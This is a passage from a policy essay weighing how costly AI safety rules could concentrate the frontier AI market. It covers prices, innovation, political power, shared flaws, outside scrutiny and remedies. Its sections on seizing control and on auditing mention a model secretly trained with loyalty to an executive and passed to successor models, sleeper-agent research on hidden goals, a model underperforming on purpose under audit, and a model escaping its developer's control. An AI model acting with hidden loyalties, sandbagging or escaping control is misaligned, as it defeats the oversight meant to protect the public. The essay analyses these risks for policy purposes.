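In the invented market from earlier, each firm's margin is one divided by the number of firms, so customers pay 11 percent above running costs with ten firms, 33 percent with four, 50 percent with three and 100 percent with two. Going from ten firms to nine raises the price by about 1 percent, while going from three to two raises it by a third. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) finds the same pattern in a standard model of competition, where most of the change comes between one firm and a handful. Concentration also has a benefit in its model, because larger profits make it easier to pay for sharing AI's gains with the public, though somebody still has to capture those profits for the public.

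AI prices have fallen steeply. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent within 20 months of GPT-4's release, and that many observers thought the leading labs were barely covering their running costs. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) when it launched o3 in 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. Even a monopolist would lower its price when its costs fell, so these cuts don't prove that competition is working perfectly, but they do make it hard to argue that the three or four labs at the frontier are already gouging their customers.

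Customers who can't easily switch providers are in a weaker position. Brookings reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how other software connected to GPT-3.5. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that forecasts of large productivity gains assume broad access to affordable AI, which depends partly on how cheaply users can switch.

Economists have debated for decades whether monopoly also slows innovation. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a competitive firm, because a better product partly replaces one it already profits from. Suppose customers buy 100 − P million units at a price of P dollars, and an invention would cut the cost of making each unit from $60 to $50. A monopolist facing no threat from newcomers would raise its profit from $400 million to $625 million, a gain of $225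 million. If competing firms were all selling at $60, an inventor could charge just under $60, sell about 40 million units and earn about $400 million.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist gains more from inventing when a newcomer would otherwise do it. The newcomer would undercut the monopolist and leave it with nothing, so inventing first is worth the full $625 million. A rule that shut out every possible newcomer would therefore cut the monopolist's reward for inventing by almost two-thirds without changing its market share.

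Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms drive much of economic progress, and that the hope of temporary monopoly profits makes expensive research worthwhile. In 2005 Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt and three colleagues combined this with the view that competition spurs innovation. When rivals are level, tougher competition pushes each of them to get ahead. When one is far behind, tougher competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it may stop trying. Aghion and his colleagues found an inverted U in British data from 1973 to 1994, with the most patenting at middling levels of competition. Aamir Hashmi ran a similar test on American manufacturers in 2013 and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, so the inverted U doesn't hold everywhere.

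Goldstein and Salib think AI may be near the top of the curve. About four firms can earn high profits at the frontier, and followers take those profits away within months, which forces the leaders to invent something new. If they're right, a costly rule that removed the followers would damage innovation more than its effect on market share suggests. But nobody has measured where AI sits on the curve.

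All this assumes that faster innovation is good. A patient waiting for a new drug would agree, but someone who wants labs to wait 90 days before using a new model for research would not, at least at the frontier. That person would see a monopolist that innovates slowly as almost a good outcome. But a lab with no rivals may be as slow to improve a cancer-screening tool, or its own safety methods, as it is to build a model that can improve itself. A speed limit could apply only to building self-improving models.

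### Political power

A company can use its profits to influence the rules that protect those profits. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who thinks a firm with market power has the money to gain political influence and more reason to want it, and that this influence then helps the firm keep its market. Heads of AI companies already have access to political leaders that a startup founder lacks. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

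Governments can still overrule the labs. The export controls of June 2026 made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls within weeks after informal negotiations. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that governments could lose this power if one provider became too big to fail. If the army or the tax office couldn't function without a lab's model, officials would have much less leverage over the lab.

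More competition might not reduce these harms much. Goldstein and Salib describe a future, around 2045, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition is so fierce that the companies have no power over prices and earn profit margins of about 1 percent, yet Goldstein and Salib still call them "immensely powerful." Politicians will listen to a company that employs their country's AI workforce, whatever its profit margin.

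#### Seizing control

Davidson and colleagues worry that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, which would be worse than lobbying. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. A president could replace them with AI loyal only to the president. A lab's chief executive could secretly build loyalty to himself into a model, have that model pass the loyalty on to its successors, and wait until the military had bought them. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

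All of this requires AI far more capable than anything that existed when they wrote, in April 2025. The evidence is mostly reasoning about what such AI would make possible. The closest experimental evidence is the "sleeper agent," a model that researchers trained to hide its real goal until it could act on it. This shows that a model can have a hidden goal, but not that anyone could hide one from an army's testers.

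They consider the danger much greater with one frontier project than with several, though still serious with several. More labs mean more people who might attempt a takeover. If each lab had a 1 percent chance of having a leader who would try, four labs would have about a 4 percent chance of at least one attempt. Four labs would be safer than one only if the presence of rivals cut an attempt's chance of success by more than about three-quarters. That is plausible, since rivals with equally good AI could detect a plot or help a government resist it.

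The measures Davidson and colleagues recommend would also be expensive. They want labs to audit models for secret loyalties, have several independent groups attack their safeguards, and build security that holds even against senior executives. A law requiring all this might make a takeover easier by driving out a smaller lab, but harder at every lab that remained. The audits seem likely to matter more than the lost lab if four labs become three, but they might not if two become one.

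### When many users share a flaw

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. The update did so much damage because so many organizations used the same product.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose 1,000 hospitals rely on AI, and every model has a 1 percent chance each year of developing a flaw that makes it unusable. If all the hospitals use one model, there is a 1 percent chance each year that they all lose it together. If they split evenly among ten models whose flaws are independent, an average of ten hospitals a year would still be affected, but a total failure is practically impossible. Hospitals whose model has failed can send patients to those whose models still work.

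Customers experienced a mild form of this when those export controls took effect. The order covered only foreign nationals, but within hours Anthropic disabled its two most capable models for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Customers with a second supplier could switch, which they couldn't have done under a monopoly.

Some shared failures never make the news. If most employers screen applicants with the same model, someone it underrates for an odd reason may get no interviews anywhere. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that hiring can get worse overall when firms share one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each firm used before.

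The number of AI companies can overstate the variety of models behind their products. Hundreds of application startups may run on the same lab's model and inherit its flaws, and separate labs may train on much the same data. A rule that removed an independent model developer could change the risk of shared flaws a good deal more than one that closed half of those startups, which would hardly change it.

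Having more models also raises the chance that at least one of them develops the flaw in a given year, from 1 percent with one model to almost 10 percent with ten. That increase is worth accepting when a flaw hurts only the model's own users, because hospitals that use other models are unaffected. But if the flaw is that a model might escape its developer's control and harm everybody, using a different model is no protection, and each additional model adds to the risk of disaster.

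### Who can still check the labs

To judge whether a frontier model is safe, an outsider needs access to it and the skill to know what to look for. Many people with that skill already work at companies. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022. If the number of labs shrank, a growing share of experts would be people who worked for one of the remaining labs, used to, or hoped to.

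Davidson and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which one project is far ahead of everyone else. Nobody outside it would be technically able to audit it, because the auditor's tools would be years behind the model under test and the model might underperform on purpose. With two or three labs at a similar level, a government could hire people from one to check another, or compare their results and ask why only one had found a problem.

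But competition can also reduce scrutiny. Korinek and Vipra recall that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, most labs shared their findings about model design quite freely, a practice that rivalry ended. A lab with no competitors would have less reason to keep secrets, although it might still keep them to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits.

The law can also create scrutiny that the market doesn't. Three labs with evaluators working inside them and a duty to report accidents would be easier to monitor than ten labs with neither. The loss of outside checks is therefore a strong objection to rules that only require paperwork, but a weaker one to rules that fund independent testing. Nobody seems to have measured how the number of labs affects how many flaws outsiders find.

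### Whether unaccountable power is wrong in itself

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person can be unfree without anyone interfering with them. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives a cruel order but could give one tomorrow. Pettit calls this domination, the capacity to interfere in someone's life without being forced to consider their interests. Elizabeth Anderson has made a similar complaint about employers, who she says run private governments in which their workers have no vote.

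Suppose an AI lab is perfectly safe and charges low prices, but no rival could catch up in ten years and no court or regulator can overrule it. After careful thought, it decides that its AI shouldn't help people write political speeches, and every candidate in the country has to manage without it. On Pettit's view, the candidates and voters have a complaint even if the decision has only good effects, such as better elections, because they had no say in it and can't appeal it.

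Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that the likelihood of interference is what matters. If the lab is certain to behave well, people have lost no significant freedom, and the slave example troubles us because real masters are never that reliable. This is a good reply in the imaginary case, but it is less useful in practice because nobody can be certain how a lab's next chief executive will behave.

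If a regulator could reverse the imaginary lab's decisions and a candidate could take it to court, most of the complaint would disappear, even if the lab kept all its customers and the market stayed just as concentrated. If instead ten labs competed without a regulator, the candidate could switch to another lab. But switching helps only customers. Someone living near a laboratory where one of the ten models was helping an amateur grow viruses would have to rely on regulators or courts to hold the lab that made the model accountable.

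So the argument from domination is an argument against labs that nobody can overrule, which can result from having few labs or few laws. A critic who uses it against a safety rule has to show that the rule would leave the surviving labs less accountable than labs are today. A rule that a few labs wrote for themselves might well do that, but a rule with outside inspectors and a right of appeal probably wouldn't.

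### The case for keeping the frontier small

A thief needs to break into only one lab to steal a model. If each lab had an independent 5 percent chance each year of losing its most dangerous model to hackers, the chance of at least one such theft in a year would be 14 percent with three labs and 40 percent with ten. Government security experts are also scarce, so three labs could each get more of their time. Spies would concentrate on the remaining labs, however, so the benefit of having fewer targets would be a little smaller than this calculation gives.

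When only a few firms hold the frontier, fewer people can use the most dangerous abilities. Korinek and Vipra, who generally want AI markets to stay competitive, accept that releasing model weights would no longer be feasible if the models posed severe risks. They write that policymakers may then have to give up some of the benefits of competition to protect people from greater harm. CNAS likewise thinks a more dispersed market would make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on safety.

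#### One project instead of several

The extreme case is a single AGI project for the United States and its allies. A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, calls it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad overall.

A single project would end the race between Western labs, but it could either ease or intensify the race with China. It would probably make model weights harder for China to steal. It might also prompt China to try harder, or to slow the Americans down by other means, such as blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if the project's founders had justified it as a way to beat China, they might find it politically impossible to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

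Forethought tentatively guesses that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power in a few hands. But it recommends that people work on improving whichever arrangement comes about, instead of pushing for a single project. Forethought describes the essay as a rough research note. It lists considerations and ends with this guess, and a firmer conclusion may not be possible.

The guess doesn't fully apply to costly rules, which might reduce the number of frontier labs from four to three. Most of the danger Forethought has in mind comes from reducing several labs to one.

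#### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against keeping powerful AI in few hands. They say policies meant to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce and make society fragile. When someone leaks a model or learns to train one cheaply, the policies fail and nobody has prepared. Until then, the policies concentrate the market, so more people depend on the same few models and are exposed to the same flaws.

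One view is that defenses belong in the systems attackers exploit. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email provider can detect that a message carries a suspicious link and went to 10,000 strangers. On this view, money is better spent on filtering email, repairing software and screening orders of dangerous DNA than on guarding model weights. These defenses also work against attacks that use foreign models, which American rules can't remove.

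The argument for resilience is convincing for fraud and for much of cybersecurity, where defenders can use AI too and can recover from a loss. It is weaker for harms that arrive all at once. A country can't use the lessons of an engineered pandemic to prepare for the next one if the first kills a large part of its population. Resilience also takes years to build, so even someone who favors it might want to hold back the most dangerous models until the defenses are ready.

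### Remedies that limit private power

A government could keep expensive safety rules and deal separately with the power of the labs that survive them.

#### Utility-style regulation

Electricity companies have to serve similar customers on similar terms. Korinek and Vipra suggest that AI labs might one day face the same duty, which would stop a lab from favoring its own products or its partners. OpenAI gave some companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, and founders at the Axios roundtable feared that regulators would create a similar privilege. A duty of equal access would address that fear, but it would need an exception for dangerous customers, which a lab could abuse to turn away rivals.

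Some advocates would go further and have a regulator control a lab's prices and quality. Goldstein and Salib think that would be a disaster. They argue that even the best researchers disagree about which methods will work, and that the only way to find out is to let many companies make expensive bets. Their argument applies much less to a simple duty of equal access, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks the expensive bets are themselves the problem.

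#### Antitrust

Antitrust authorities can block mergers, but AI companies have found ways around merger review. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google soon made similar arrangements with the startups Adept and Character.ai. If a costly rule weakened a mid-sized lab, one of the leaders would probably try to absorb it this way. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to watch such deals and to have stronger powers to stop them beforehand, because nobody can take back the knowledge a company gains from them.

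But antitrust law can't make a lab stay open if it is losing money. Authorities can also be slow. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a platform must meet the size criteria for three years, a very long time in AI, before its special duties apply. American authorities have even less reach over chip packaging and chip-printing machines, where concentration is worst, because the companies are foreign.

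Authorities could also require labs to support common technical standards, so that a business could switch models without rewriting its software. This looks like one of the safest remedies, because it limits a lab's hold over its customers without giving anyone new dangerous capabilities. Forcing labs to share research would do more for competition, but it could also help people who would misuse the technology catch up.

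#### Public development

A government could build frontier AI itself, and voters could in principle dismiss the people in charge. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public lab would do well, because it would have to compete with everyone else for the same few engineers. More seriously, moving frontier AI from a company to a government might only change who is tempted to misuse it, since Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to do so.

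Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives reasons to prefer a project led by a coalition of democratic governments, so that no single president would control it, under an interim arrangement with a fixed end. Another design would have one closely watched project train the basic model and private companies compete to adapt and sell it. The project would not be allowed to charge monopoly prices or use the model for its own ends. It is hard to say whether anyone could enforce those limits on the organization with the best AI in the world.

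#### A regulator with both jobs

Demis Hassabis proposed in 2026 that AI companies form a self-regulatory body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart answer that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and because a government agency supervises it. They would put one new agency in charge of both safety testing and competition. Such an agency could notice when a safety rule was about to put a company out of business and look for a version that costs less to follow. It would also give a powerful lab a single agency to pressure.

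### How estimates of catastrophic risk change the answer

People who agree about all of these harms can still disagree about whether to accept them, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose a rule that removes one frontier lab would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, whatever that risk is, but add one percentage point to the chance that some group seizes lasting power. For someone who considers such a seizure half as bad as the catastrophe, that added chance is as bad as an extra half a percentage point of catastrophe risk.

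| Estimated risk of catastrophe | Reduction from losing a lab | Net effect after subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.1 points | 0.4 points worse |
| 5 percent | 0.5 points | Even |
| 30 percent | 3 points | 2.5 points better |

These numbers are invented, and higher prices, shared failures and weaker scrutiny would all raise the break-even point. But the numbers explain why the two sides so often fail to address each other's arguments. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent thinks the rule gives a few companies a great deal of power for almost no benefit, while someone who puts it at 30 percent thinks the benefit easily justifies that power.

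If a common speed limit or better audits could reduce the risk just as much while leaving every lab in business, even the person at 30 percent would have no reason to want fewer labs. Concentration would then be a side effect to minimize.

The estimates of catastrophe and takeover also tend to move together. If AI turns out to be a modest technology, labs are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and Korinek and Vipra expect that market concentration would be "a footnote in economic history." If AI becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone, whoever controls it will also be very hard to remove. Someone who raises their estimate of catastrophe from 1 to 30 percent because they now expect much more capable AI should therefore probably raise their estimate of a takeover too. The table holds the takeover estimate constant. If the added chance of a takeover rose from one percentage point to six,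 the two sides of the bargain would be equal again.
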